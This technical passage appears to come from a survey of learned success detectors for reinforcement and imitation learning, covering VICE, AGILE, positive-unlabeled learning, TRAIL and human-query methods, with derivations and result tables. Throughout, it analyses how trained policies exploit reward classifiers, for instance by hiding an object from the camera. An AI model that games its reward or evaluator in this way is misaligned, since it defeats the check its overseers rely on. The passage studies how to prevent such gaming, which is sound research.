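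Their proof concerns whole trajectories. When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the idea, trajectory-level estimates turned out to be so noisy that the agent learned very poorly, so they scored one state and action at a time. They called the result AIRL. VICE adopts its discriminator and lets the event's probability take the place of the learned reward:

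D(s, a) = p_θ(e = 1 | s, a) / ( p_θ(e = 1 | s, a) + π(a | s) )

Training alternates between the detector D and the policy, as in GAIL. After each update of D, the program computes the reward as log D − log(1 − D), and the policy trains on it with the rule for the chosen query.

An ordinary discriminator stops being informative once the policy matches the examples, and the built-in π addresses this problem. Suppose that in some state the examples contain the action "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20%, and the policy has learned to do the same. D is then 0.5 for both actions. An ordinary discriminator would give both the same reward, which is why Fu, Luo and Levine reject GAIL's discriminator as a reward. In the AIRL form, D = 0.5 means that p_θ equals π, so the network still gives "left" a higher value (0.8) than "right" (0.2).

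The remaining reward is partly a preference for the expert's actions, and Fu, Luo and Levine warn that such a reward can mislead an agent once its actions have different effects. They therefore restrict part of the network to states alone. Filling in π(a|s) also accounts only for which action the policy chooses in a state, not for how often it visits that state. Finn and colleagues proved independence from the policy for trajectories, but it holds only partly here, and critics object that VICE's scores depend on where the other states came from.

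As Singh and colleagues point out, the formula also needs an action for every success example. Users do not naturally have these actions, since a photograph of a mug on a coaster, for example, does not contain one. Singh and colleagues' version of VICE draws the missing action from the current policy.

A referee for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that VICE's reward contradicted the theory. The theorem rewards the agent with log p(e = 1 | s, a), while the algorithm uses log D − log(1 − D), and the referee called this "a big gap between theory and practice". The gap closes if D has the form above. Then D/(1 − D) = p_θ/π, and so

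log D − log(1 − D) = log p_θ(e = 1 | s, a) − log π(a | s)

If p_θ = 0.6 and π = 0.2, then D = 0.75 and both sides equal 1.10. The first term on the right is the theorem's reward. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is the entropy bonus that maximum entropy reinforcement learning already adds. The referee would have been right about an ordinary discriminator, because the same expression would depend on the relative frequencies of examples and attempts and fall to zero once they matched. The referee also asked which of the two forms the paper used, and raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

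### The comparison with a fixed classifier

Fu, Singh and colleagues compared policies trained by VICE with policies trained on a fixed classifier, an experiment missing from the AGILE paper. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a target position. In Pusher, an arm pushes an object to a target, and in Maze, the agent finds its way to a goal. The table gives the final distance to the goal over five trials, so lower is better.

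| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 |

VICE finished closer to the goal than the fixed classifier in all six comparisons. The margin was largest for Ant, where the fixed classifier finished four to six times as far away as VICE, and smallest in the maze, where VICE's final distance was about two fifths shorter. Distance measures the true outcome, so a lenient detector cannot make these results look better than they are. The choice of query hardly mattered for VICE, presumably because an agent that has reached a fixed position can stay there and satisfy both ALL and ANY.

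The distances are weaker evidence of what caused the difference. A policy can end up far from the goal because it exploited the classifier, by finding a state that the classifier wrongly accepts, or because the classifier's scores were too flat to guide it. As with AGILE's block shapes, the classifier's final scores would show which happened.

Fu, Singh and colleagues also trained agents on the true binary reward, which is given only when the event happens. VICE outperformed this reward on Ant and Pusher, but not in the maze. The researchers attribute the advantage to shaping, since a log-probability can rise gradually as the agent approaches the goal, while a binary reward cannot. The result therefore does not mean that VICE's detector identified the goal more accurately than the true reward. A reward based on the true distance would have been a stronger baseline, because it also guides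 the agent toward the goal.

Later experiments support the shaping explanation but show that VICE does not always produce a well-shaped reward. Singh and colleagues compared their version of VICE with a fixed classifier and with the true sparse reward on three simulated tasks, using only camera images and ten success pictures per task. VICE learned to push a mug onto a coaster in all five runs, while the other two methods learned it in only some. On opening a cabinet door, VICE succeeded in some runs, while each of the others failed in nearly all. But they note that a neural network's output can jump from "failure" to "success" after a tiny change in the image, which makes the learned reward about as sparse as the binary one. They smoothed the learned reward by training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. This greatly improved results on opening the door and picking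 up a ball, but slightly worsened them on pushing the mug.

VICE also failed on harder tasks in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), which compared several methods on simulated manipulation tasks, giving each method 200 success states per task. The paper's implementation of VICE solved a simple reaching task but made no progress on picking an object out of a bin or hammering a nail.

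### How strong was the fixed classifier?

The fixed classifier in the VICE experiments is a weak baseline because its negatives came from a random policy. A four-legged robot that moves its joints at random does not get far, so most of its negatives would lie near the starting point. Such data gives the classifier no basis for scoring a distant position that is not the goal. The comparison shows that updating a classifier on the policy's attempts is better than training it once on random behaviour, but not that it is better than training it once on well-chosen failures. Singh and colleagues observe that the degree of exploitation depends strongly on how the negatives are supplied.

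Roboticists now build much better fixed classifiers. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by physical guidance, trains a classifier on about 3,000 negatives and 1,500 positives per task, all recorded before policy training, and then freezes it. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot, because these reduce false positives. A person who knows the task can stage a half-inserted module in seconds, but a random policy would almost never produce one.

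A policy can train on a fixed classifier without being misled by it. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) present a software package for training physical robots that offers both a plain binary classifier and VICE as sources of reward. They used the plain classifier for their two image-rewarded tasks, threading a cable into a clip and moving an object between bins, and the trained policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each. They did not test VICE on these tasks, so the result doesn't show which is better.

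The conditions in SERL gave the policy little opportunity to exploit errors in its classifier, though. Each policy started from 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from such earlier data. The arm worked in an area 20 to 30 centimetres across, and training took between half an hour and two hours. A robot that explores more widely, for longer and without demonstrations, has more chances to reach a state that its classifier misjudges.

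Negatives may not be necessary. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on successful recordings to predict how a scene changes when a task is going well. The reward measures how closely the robot's actual motion agrees with the predicted change, so a wrong move lowers the reward even if the scene still looks nearly finished. They froze this model before training policies and report less reward hacking than with rewards that estimate progress. However, their method needs recordings of the whole task, while VICE needs only examples of the finished state.

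A more informative test of VICE would train the fixed classifier on the same success examples, with either staged near misses or attempts saved from an earlier VICE run as negatives. If the fixed classifier still performed worse, VICE's advantage would have to come from updating the classifier during training rather than from having better negatives.

### What an instruction would add

Each detector in these experiments served one task and took no language input. To follow instructions, the model would have to estimate p(e = 1 | s, a, c), the probability that instruction c is satisfied. This requires little change to the mathematics. The normalising sum Z becomes a separate sum for each instruction, so the negatives for c have to be attempts that the policy made when given c, which is how AGILE already pairs them.

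Suppose the instructions "open the upper drawer" and "open the middle drawer" are equally common, and the policy opens the upper drawer half the time whichever instruction it receives. Half of all positive examples then show the upper drawer open, and so do half of all attempts, so a detector that ignores the instruction scores this state 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 under both instructions. An ordinary discriminator that uses the instruction should score the state 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 under the first instruction and 0/(0 + 0.5) = 0 under the second. The same image has to count as success under one instruction and failure under the other, which never happens with a single-goal detector.

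This also makes a new kind of error possible, in which the agent competently does what a different instruction would have required. The wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack* are of this kind. When Luo and colleagues replaced the Robometer detector with RoboReward-8B, another fixed detector that reads instructions, successes and wrong-object failures again rose together in all three training runs. VICE's experiments could not show whether co-training removes this error, because the detector never had to distinguish between goals.

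Sharing one detector among many instructions could also reduce the number of examples VICE needs. Singh and colleagues put that number at around 50,000 success images for a single image-based task, which would be impractical to collect for every instruction a user might give. AGILE used about 130 per instruction, though in a far simpler environment, because what its detector learned about "red" from one instruction helped with others. VICE treats each event separately, so it doesn't benefit from this overlap.

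VICE also leaves the engineer to choose the query, and the right choice depends on the instruction. "Keep the door open" requires an event at every step (ALL), "be at the table at noon" requires it at a given time (AT), and "ring the bell" requires it once (ANY). With one task, the engineer can choose the query beforehand, but an agent that accepts arbitrary sentences would have to infer it from the wording. If it inferred the wrong query, it would pursue the wrong behaviour even if its detector classified every state correctly.

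The model in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an event model that takes instructions as input. It is a vision-language model trained to estimate, from a written task description and the latest camera images, the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed. VICE's detector estimates whether the event is happening now, whereas this model can also give credit for a promising start. Training pushes the last estimate in each attempt toward the recorded outcome, and each earlier estimate toward the one that follows it.

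Wu and colleagues also compared a fixed copy of their model with one they kept updating on the policy's new attempts. On physical robots in unfamiliar conditions, the updated model improved success rates by 15% to 20% over the fixed one. The fixed copy had already learned from both successful and failed attempts, so it was a stronger baseline than the classifier in the VICE experiments. But every new attempt came with a label for whether it had succeeded, which gave the updated model new information about success. VICE has only the success examples it was given at the start.

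## The objection that the agent's attempts are not reliable examples of failure

AGILE and VICE both lower the detector's score for whatever the agent does, including its successes. Xu and Denil base their critique of adversarial training on this. They argue that a fixed detector overestimates reward, while an adversarially trained one underestimates it because successes make up more of its negative examples as the policy improves.

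Xu and Denil observed both errors in the task of lifting a toy banana. A reward model trained only on labelled images predicted too much reward. Adding a discriminator that treated the policy's attempts as negatives made the reward model predict too little, and the resulting policy was no better.

### How success can lower its own score

We can calculate when this starts from the ideal score, p/(p + q). Suppose an instruction has ten valid outcomes, each making up a tenth of the positive examples. The agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts, always reaching the same outcome, perhaps because it is the nearest. For that outcome, p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, so the score is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14. Under AGILE's rule, the agent earns no reward for it. If the agent spread its successes evenly over the ten outcomes, each would have q = 0.06 and a score of 0.1/0.16 = 0.63, which is high enough to earn the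 reward.

The agent satisfies the instruction equally often in both cases. The scores differ only because the even spread has the same proportions as the examples. The detector therefore measures resemblance to the examples rather than whether the agent satisfied the instruction.

If an instruction allows k equally common outcomes and the agent reaches its favourite in a share σ of attempts, the score is 1/(1 + kσ), which falls below one half once σ exceeds 1/k. A consistent agent therefore loses its reward sooner when the instruction allows more outcomes. The threshold is a success rate of 10% for ten outcomes and 1% for a hundred.

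In the ideal game, the agent would then switch to the outcomes it had neglected, which score 1 because no attempt has reached them. It would keep switching until its successes had the same distribution as the examples.

GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), falls gradually as the agent's success rate rises, instead of dropping to zero. At a success rate of 1%, D is 0.91 for the favourite outcome, which gives a reward of 2.40. At 60%, the reward for that outcome is 0.15. A loophole that appears in no example gets 0 at either rate, so success still gets the highest reward, but its advantage at 60% is about a sixteenth of its advantage at 1%.

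All of this assumes that the network scores each outcome separately. If it treats all ten as the same achievement, then p = 1 and q = 0.6, and a success scores 0.63 however the agent reaches it. The harm from mislabelled successes therefore depends on which outcomes the network can distinguish, and the formula does not determine that.

### Removing only the mislabelled successes

The most direct measurement comes from *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020), which Bahdanau co-wrote. The agents followed instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. The discriminator took the instruction and the whole episode as input, and the agent received its reward at the end of the episode.

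The researchers then made one change, using the simulator's record of success to remove successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples. They never gave the agent that record as a reward. The table shows the success rates on three tasks, each with a small and a large set of expert recordings.

| Task | Expert recordings | Ordinary GAIL | Successes removed from the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
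| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% |

With few recordings, the mislabelled successes lowered the agent's score by about 40 percentage points on every task. On the first task, ordinary GAIL did worse than an agent that only copied the expert's actions, which reached 67.3% with the same 2,000 recordings. With the large sets, the drop was only 1 to 2.5 points. This may be because a network can memorise 2,000 recordings and so recognise a new success as the agent's, which is much harder with 125,000.

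The problem also occurs without varied instructions. On a version of the first task where the goal was always a red ball, removing the successes raised the result from 78.5% to 99.7% with the small set. But mislabelling does not explain all the failures, since the agent still failed a third of the time at placing one object next to another when the discriminator had no mislabelled successes.

### What to do with a hundred attempts

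Outside a simulator, nobody has a record of which attempts succeeded. If 100 attempts under one instruction include 60 successes, 10 loopholes and 30 plain failures, the ordinary loss counts all 100 as failures and so mislabels the 60 successes.

At its best setting, AGILE's filter discards the 75 highest-scoring attempts out of 100. If successes and loopholes both outscore plain failures, it discards all 60 successes, all 10 loopholes and 5 of the 30 plain failures. The detector then trains on 25 negatives that it already rejects, and nothing teaches it to reject the loopholes. Keeping 40 attempts instead of 25 would include the loopholes among the negatives if they score below every success. If they score above the successes, the filter would still discard them and would keep 10 successes as negatives.

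Positive-unlabeled learning does not try to find the successes. It subtracts their expected contribution from the total. Let η be the share of attempts that succeed. Calling every attempt a failure produces a loss that comes partly from successes and partly from real failures. If the agent's successes look like the positive examples, the loss from calling the *examples* failures provides an estimate of the first part. Subtracting it leaves the second:

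(1 − η) · E_failures[ −log(1 − D) ] = E_attempts[ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E_examples[ −log(1 − D) ]

Adding the usual loss on the examples, weighted by η, gives the quantity that the detector minimises:

R(D) = η · E_examples[ −log D ] + E_attempts[ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E_examples[ −log(1 − D) ]

With η = 0.6, the second term counts 60 successes as failures and the third term cancels them, leaving the 10 loopholes and the 30 plain failures. The table compares the treatments, and its figures for positive-unlabeled learning are those after this subtraction.

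| Treatment | Successes counted as failures | Loopholes corrected | Plain failures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt is a negative | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| AGILE's filter, keeping the lowest 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Positive-unlabeled, η = 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Positive-unlabeled, η = 0.25 | 35 | 10 | 30 |

If η is too low, as in the last row, many successes remain among the failures. If η is too high, the subtraction removes more than the successes contributed. For example, if the detector scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1, and the engineer sets η to 0.7, the attempts contribute 1.42 to the loss and the subtraction removes 1.61, so the estimated loss on real failures is −0.19. A real loss of this kind cannot be negative, and a network could keep lowering the estimate by making its scores more extreme. A large network can cause the same problem even at the correct η by memorising its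 examples.

Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative version from earlier research on positive-unlabeled learning. It replaces the last two terms of R(D) with

max( −β, E_attempts[ −log(1 − D) ] − η · E_examples[ −log(1 − D) ] )

where β is a small tolerance, which they set to zero in all their adversarial imitation experiments. Once the estimate reaches this floor, the detector gains nothing by pushing it lower.

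The method has a weakness that the example of 100 attempts does not show. Minimising R(D) separately for each state gives an ideal score of ηp/q, as long as q is at least ηp. When the agent spreads its successes evenly over the ten outcomes, this score is 0.6 × 0.1/0.06 = 1, better than the ordinary discriminator's 0.63. But when the agent always uses one outcome, the score is 0.6 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.10, slightly worse than the ordinary discriminator's 0.14, because nine tenths of the subtraction goes to outcomes that the agent never produces. Positive-unlabeled learning assumes that the agent's successes are distributed like the examples. Where they are not, it relies on the network to recognise different outcomes as the same achievement.

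### Results with positive-unlabeled rewards

Xu and Denil tested the method on the walker, lifting and stacking tasks that produced the loopholes described earlier. The discriminators received only camera images and learned from 50 expert recordings each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. Xu and Denil compared the method with GAIL, strengthened by random cropping, flipping and recolouring of its images, over five runs per task.

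All versions came close to the expert at walking. In lifting, GAIL without image distortion failed from the start, while the non-negative method came close to the expert and learned faster than the strengthened GAIL. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps, and the non-negative method finished far ahead of GAIL, though short of the best possible performance.

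They also tested the lifting detectors on expert recordings left out of training. GAIL's detector accepted the recordings it had trained on throughout, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the new ones as the policy improved, because it had come to recognise particular recordings. The positive-unlabeled detector accepted every recording of both kinds. Both detectors rejected nearly all of a set of known failures.

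The results depend on η. Xu and Denil used 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking, values they found by search. In lifting, a low value made the detector reject everything and a high one made it accept everything. They also kept η constant, although the true share of successes rises during training from almost zero to the policy's final success rate. They acknowledge this and suggest changing η on a schedule or keeping a running estimate. They say in the abstract that the improvement needs no additional assumptions. This is too generous, because choosing η requires either knowing roughly how often the agent succeeds or trying several values and checking the resulting policies.

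They also point out that the loss encourages the detector to accept a certain proportion of the attempts, and that the network's own tendencies determine which ones. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed and η is 0.7, the loss encourages the detector to accept ten failed attempts as well, most likely those that exploit loopholes, because they look most like success.

A second use of the method deals with loopholes more directly. Xu and Denil kept a reward model trained on labelled images and added a discriminator that scored how closely each new state resembled the labelled ones. The agent received the predicted reward only if this score exceeded 0.5. They trained the discriminator with the labelled images as positives and the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. With this check in place, the walker lost its reward when it stopped moving, and the lifting arm lost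 its reward as soon as its gripper left the camera's view. Agents trained this way matched those trained on the true reward in lifting and reached optimal performance in stacking. When they instead trained the discriminator with all attempts as negatives, the stacking policy improved at first and then got worse.

This is good evidence that updating on the agent's attempts can close loopholes without labelling successes as failures. However, the labelled images came from every stage of an expert's training, so they covered success well. With narrower data, the discriminator might also fail to reward a valid solution that was missing from the labelled images.

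Others have since applied the idea to fixed collections of recordings, where the agent gathers no new attempts. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) trains its reward model this way to avoid treating good behaviour in a mixed collection as bad. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) likewise uses the non-negative version because treating all unlabelled data as negative penalises the positives in it. The method suits a fixed collection better than it suits co-training, because the collection's share of successes does not change.

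### Borrowing failures from other instructions

*CounterAlign* creates negatives by pairing recordings with the wrong instruction. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues had already done this with the agent's own attempts, choosing the new instruction at random. An agent that has walked to the yellow key has probably failed to "go to the red ball", so the pair is a fairly safe negative however skilled the agent becomes. They also trained a second discriminator to tell complete expert recordings from truncated ones, and averaged the two rewards. With the small sets of recordings, agents reached 98.9%, 96.5% and 98.2% on the three tasks, without any record of success. Removing the true successes had achieved only 66.7% on the last task.

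The drawback is that the discriminator is no longer trained on any attempt paired with the instruction the agent was following. The 10 loopholes among the 100 attempts would appear only as failures at other instructions. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues note that the agent could exploit the resulting errors. They also note that the new instruction may name an object that isn't in the room, and the discriminator can then identify the false pair from the first image and ignore what the agent does.

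One of their variants comes close to the experiment missing from the AGILE paper. It makes all its negatives by pairing the *expert's* recordings with wrong instructions, so the detector's training data do not depend on the agent. With the large sets and no second discriminator, agents trained with this detector succeeded 99.4%, 94.6% and 53.1% of the time. When the negatives were instead the agent's attempts paired with wrong instructions, the rates were 99.5%, 99.5% and 99.1%. The researchers think the agent exploited the detector that had never been trained on the agent's behaviour. If they are right, the agent's attempts are valuable training data even when nobody labels them as failures at the instruction the agent was given.

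Adding the discriminator for truncated recordings, which also does not depend on the agent, removed most of the advantage. The detector without attempts then reached 99.7%, 96.7% and 99.6%. On two of the three tasks, well-chosen negatives helped as much as the agent's own attempts.

They also tried the opposite, adding a discriminator that ignored the instruction and treated every attempt as a failure. With the small sets, this reduced the success rate from 90.3% to 64.2% at going to an object and from 91.4% to 59.4% at placing one object next to another, even though the other half of the reward came from the better detector.

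### When only irrelevant differences remain

The other half of the objection is that once the agent also completes the task, the discriminator can tell it from the expert only by differences that have nothing to do with the task. The discriminator's loss still rewards it for telling them apart, so it learns those differences.

Suppose every positive example shows a lifted object, 90% of the examples are in bright light, and the agent works in bright light half the time. While the agent lifts the object in only 2% of its attempts, a success in dim light scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91. Once it succeeds in 90% of its attempts, a success in dim light scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 0.18, and one in bright light scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45) = 0.67. Whether a success passes now depends on the light, which the agent cannot change, so the reward has become partly random from the agent's perspective.

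Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this in a simulation with no deliberate differences between expert and agent. A robot arm had to lift a red block. Ordinary discriminators worked well enough until the researchers put two more blocks on the table, and then every version of GAIL performed worse. The discriminators had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 human demonstrations. Starting the agent's training episodes from those same positions improved performance considerably, which confirms this explanation.

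Blurring the images or shrinking the network does not reliably prevent this, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to judge whether the arm has lifted it. It should ignore the positions of the other blocks, but general-purpose regularisation cannot specify which blocks those are.

Their method, TRAIL, supplies that information through what they call constraining sets. These are two collections of images, one from the expert and one from the agent, that differ only in irrelevant ways. By default they consist of the first ten frames of each episode, when nobody has done anything yet. If the discriminator can tell the expert's opening frames from the agent's, it must be using an irrelevant cue. Let G be the ordinary objective, which is higher when the discriminator separates expert from agent better. TRAIL maximises

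G(expert, agent) − 1{accuracy on the constraining sets ≥ ½} · G(expert's early frames, agent's early frames)

The second term applies only when the discriminator does at least as well as chance on the early frames, and it penalises the discriminator for separating them.

TRAIL also uses *actor early stopping*, which ends an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so the negative examples contain few finished successes. Żołna, Reed and colleagues found that stopping on true success worked even better, which fits the view that mislabelled successes drive the discriminator towards irrelevant cues.

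On four manipulation tasks, including stacking and insertion, TRAIL reached the level of the human demonstrators. GAIL failed, and GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on all four. The numbers are clearest for the lifting task, where the maximum reward is 200, one point for each step the block is up. The table shows the best reward in the first twelve hours of training.

| Lifting task | Images distorted in training | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
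|---|---|---|---|
| One block | yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| One block | no | about 115 | about 165 |
| Two extra blocks | yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Two extra blocks | no | about 5 | about 10 |

Early stopping was enough with a single block. With the extra blocks, success depended on using the constraining sets together with random distortion of the images. TRAIL also worked when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the agent's.

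One control experiment makes GAIL's successes harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame 0, equivalent to a discriminator that relies entirely on irrelevant cues. On the one-block task, the agent still earned about half as much reward as with TRAIL, but with the extra blocks it learned nothing. The policy's own training data included the expert's recordings, so it could learn which behaviour to copy even from this rule. A policy with such recordings may therefore succeed with a discriminator that has learned nothing about the goal.

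Applying TRAIL to AGILE would take extra work because AGILE's positive examples show only finished goals, so there are no early frames. Someone would have to photograph the expert's scene before the work began, or run a random policy in both settings, which Żołna, Reed and colleagues found about equally effective. Early frames also cannot show a difference that appears only later, such as a human operator's smoother movements.

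*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) later tested the remedies for both halves of the objection on the same data. It trained reward models on a small set of successful robot recordings and a large unlabelled set, then used those rewards to train policies on the same recordings. On a sliding task, policies earned an average of 214 with positive-unlabeled learning, 224 with TRAIL and 173 with ordinary regularisation. On stacking a banana, they earned 257, 178 and 232 respectively. Giving every unlabelled recording a reward of zero earned 58 on sliding and 208 on stacking. Positive-unlabeled learning was more dependable than TRAIL, and it used η = 0.5 for every task. But these reward models never had to keep up with a changing policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about how policies exploit a co-trained detector.

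### Looking for cues that stay the same

Constraining sets require someone to know where irrelevant differences will appear. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to remove this requirement by looking for cues that mean the same thing in several settings. For example, bright light is an unstable cue if it appears in most of one expert's recordings but only half of another's. A lifted block is a stable cue because it appears equally often in both experts' successes.

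Their penalty multiplies the discriminator's output by a dummy number w, set to 1, and measures how the loss L in each setting e would change if w changed:

penalty = λ · ( ∂L_e / ∂w at w = 1 )²

If the discriminator uses stable cues, changing w would not improve the fit in any setting, so the penalty is zero. If it relies on the light, a larger w would fit the first expert's data better, and a smaller w would fit the second's better.

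The penalty raised average performance in all sixteen comparisons with unregularised methods on simulated walking and running robots. For a four-legged robot trained with GAIL and a policy method that reuses old data, the score rose from 2,163 to 4,291. Results often varied widely between runs. On a simpler navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit, but with λ at 0.1, the penalty improved four of the eight comparisons and worsened the other four. They had not yet tried the method on camera images, where lighting and background would matter most.

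The method needs data from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest either pooling several experts or storing attempts from different stages of the policy's training. Storing attempts seems risky for a goal detector. A lifted block separates expert from agent well early in training and poorly later, whereas a difference in gripper colour separates them equally well throughout. A penalty on unstable cues could suppress the lifted block and keep the colour. Pooling experts who use different grippers would avoid this.

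### Recent tests of the discriminator's accuracy

Two robotics papers from late 2026 suggest that how accurately the discriminator separates expert from agent is a poor guide to whether it has these faults. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained a GAIL agent to play a table game in which each player moves a peg to hit a ball. The agent played badly, even though the discriminator was right only 55% to 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected when the agent matches the expert. The researchers found that the discriminator's score fell steadily with the peg's distance from the ball. It had learned that experts stay close to the ball, which is true but is not the point of the game. They suspect that it may also have told expert and agent apart by the size of their actions alone.

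In *TAD*, by contrast, the first version of the discriminator saw the robot's state and actions and reached about 99.8% accuracy within a few steps. The robot's success rate barely changed, from 26.2% before training to 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy was between 70% and 80% did not help. A later version, which saw only the positions of the robot's joints, reached 68.8%, and 76.6% after further training with more policy updates per round.

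The policy's low learning rate may have been the main problem, rather than the inclusion of actions, which offered an easy irrelevant cue. With joint positions alone and the old learning rate, success was still 26.2%. It jumped only with a higher learning rate, though the researchers changed several settings between runs. The final discriminator also gets no information about the object that the robot is supposed to put on a plate, because its input contains only joint positions. In one test the robot put the object down correctly, then picked it up again and took it away.

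### Letting something else judge success

Recent work on language models answers the objection differently, by no longer using one discriminator to judge both success and resemblance. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic compares the model's answer with an expert's and either picks the better one or declares a tie. A good answer then does not have to count as a failure just because the model wrote it. The researchers adopted this design after a critic that judged answers one at a time made training unstable. As the model approached the expert's level, that critic had less and less evidence for telling their answers apart. The researchers describe the tie option as crucial to performance.

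*Right in the Right Way* uses a separate program to check whether each answer is correct, and trains the discriminator only on the model's correct answers and on human ones. The discriminator's negative examples are therefore all correct, which does no harm because it only judges whether a correct answer resembles a human's. This solves the labelling problem completely, but it requires the kind of checker that AGILE was meant to replace.

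For tasks without a checker, *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) starts from one trusted answer to each question and treats the model's own answers as unlabelled, since some may also be correct. The model then ranks its answers by comparing them with the trusted one. The quality of the ranking depends on whether the model can recognise a correct answer that looks different from the trusted one.

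That kind of recognition has a limit that no choice of loss can remove. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 attempts end in a state unlike any of the examples. Those ten may be loopholes or a valid way of carrying out the instruction that the examples left out. The examples and attempts are the same in either case, so a detector trained only on them will give the ten the same scores. Only new information about whether the ten succeeded can distinguish the two cases.

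## The view that closing loopholes takes new human labels

Asking a person is the most direct way to find out whether an unfamiliar attempt succeeded. Co-training alone cannot determine this, because in AGILE and VICE the only direct evidence of success is the positive examples that people supplied at the start.

Singh and colleagues think this reliance on the initial examples is why VICE needs so many of them, and they propose having a person judge a few of the robot's attempts during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

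### Asking about the highest-scoring attempt

Labelling every state by hand would give the robot a very accurate reward, but a training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of states. Singh and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ), therefore uses human labels for only a few dozen. At fixed intervals, the program finds the state with the highest detector score since the last query and shows its image to a person, who says whether the task is complete. The program then adds the labelled state to the detector's training data, updates the detector and resumes training the policy.

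Research on active learning, which studies how to choose examples for labelling, suggests asking for labels where the model is least certain. For a detector that answers yes or no, those are the states that score near 0.5. Singh and colleagues report that this rule did not work very well, but they give no figures. They explain that the detector has to avoid false positives, which the policy learns to exploit, but doesn't have to be accurate everywhere.

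Suppose a robot should push a mug onto a coaster, and the detector gives a score of 0.02 to a mug far from the coaster, 0.50 to a mug halfway onto it, and 0.97 to an image in which the arm hides the mug. The reward is the logarithm of the score, so the rewards are −3.91, −0.69 and −0.03. The uncertainty rule selects the image of the mug halfway on for a human to label. The label makes the detector more precise about where success begins, but the policy still gets the highest reward by hiding the mug. Singh and colleagues' rule selects the image of the hidden mug first, and a "no" label trains the detector to reject it.

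Their rule also wastes fewer questions, since most states are obvious failures. But it is poor at finding false negatives. If the detector gives a low score to a valid outcome that the examples left out, nothing in the rule leads the program to show that outcome to a person. This matters more for instructions that allow many outcomes.

### Combining the questions with VICE

RAQ learns from only about 0.1% of the states that the robot visits. VICE learns from all of them but treats them all as negatives, even the successes. Singh and colleagues combined the two in VICE-RAQ, which trains VICE's discriminator as usual and also has a person label the highest-scoring state at fixed intervals. If the person labels the state a success, the program adds it to the positive examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the state already counts as a negative.

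The query rule is meant to catch false positives, but in VICE-RAQ only a "yes" answer has any effect, and it corrects a false negative. So the agent's attempts still close the loopholes, while the labels counteract the problem Xu and Denil raised, that successes among the negatives lower the score that success receives.

In the earlier case of ten valid outcomes, the ideal score of an ordinary discriminator was only 0.14 for the outcome that the agent reached in 60% of its attempts. If there were 80 positive examples to begin with, adding 20 "yes" answers about that outcome would raise its share of the positives from 8 in 80 to 28 in 100, and its ideal score to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.6) = 0.32. The score would more than double but stay below one half, because the agent's successes would still be among the negatives.

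A person's "no" would be more useful in AGILE, which filters out high-scoring attempts. If a person rejected some of those attempts, the program could safely put them back among the negatives. Singh and colleagues did not test human labels in AGILE.

### Results on a physical robot

Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm, using only camera images, to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth smoothly over a box, and put a book into any free slot on a shelf. Each task started with 80 pictures of success. Training took one to four hours of robot time per task, and the table gives the success rates over 10 trials.

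| Task | Robot time | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

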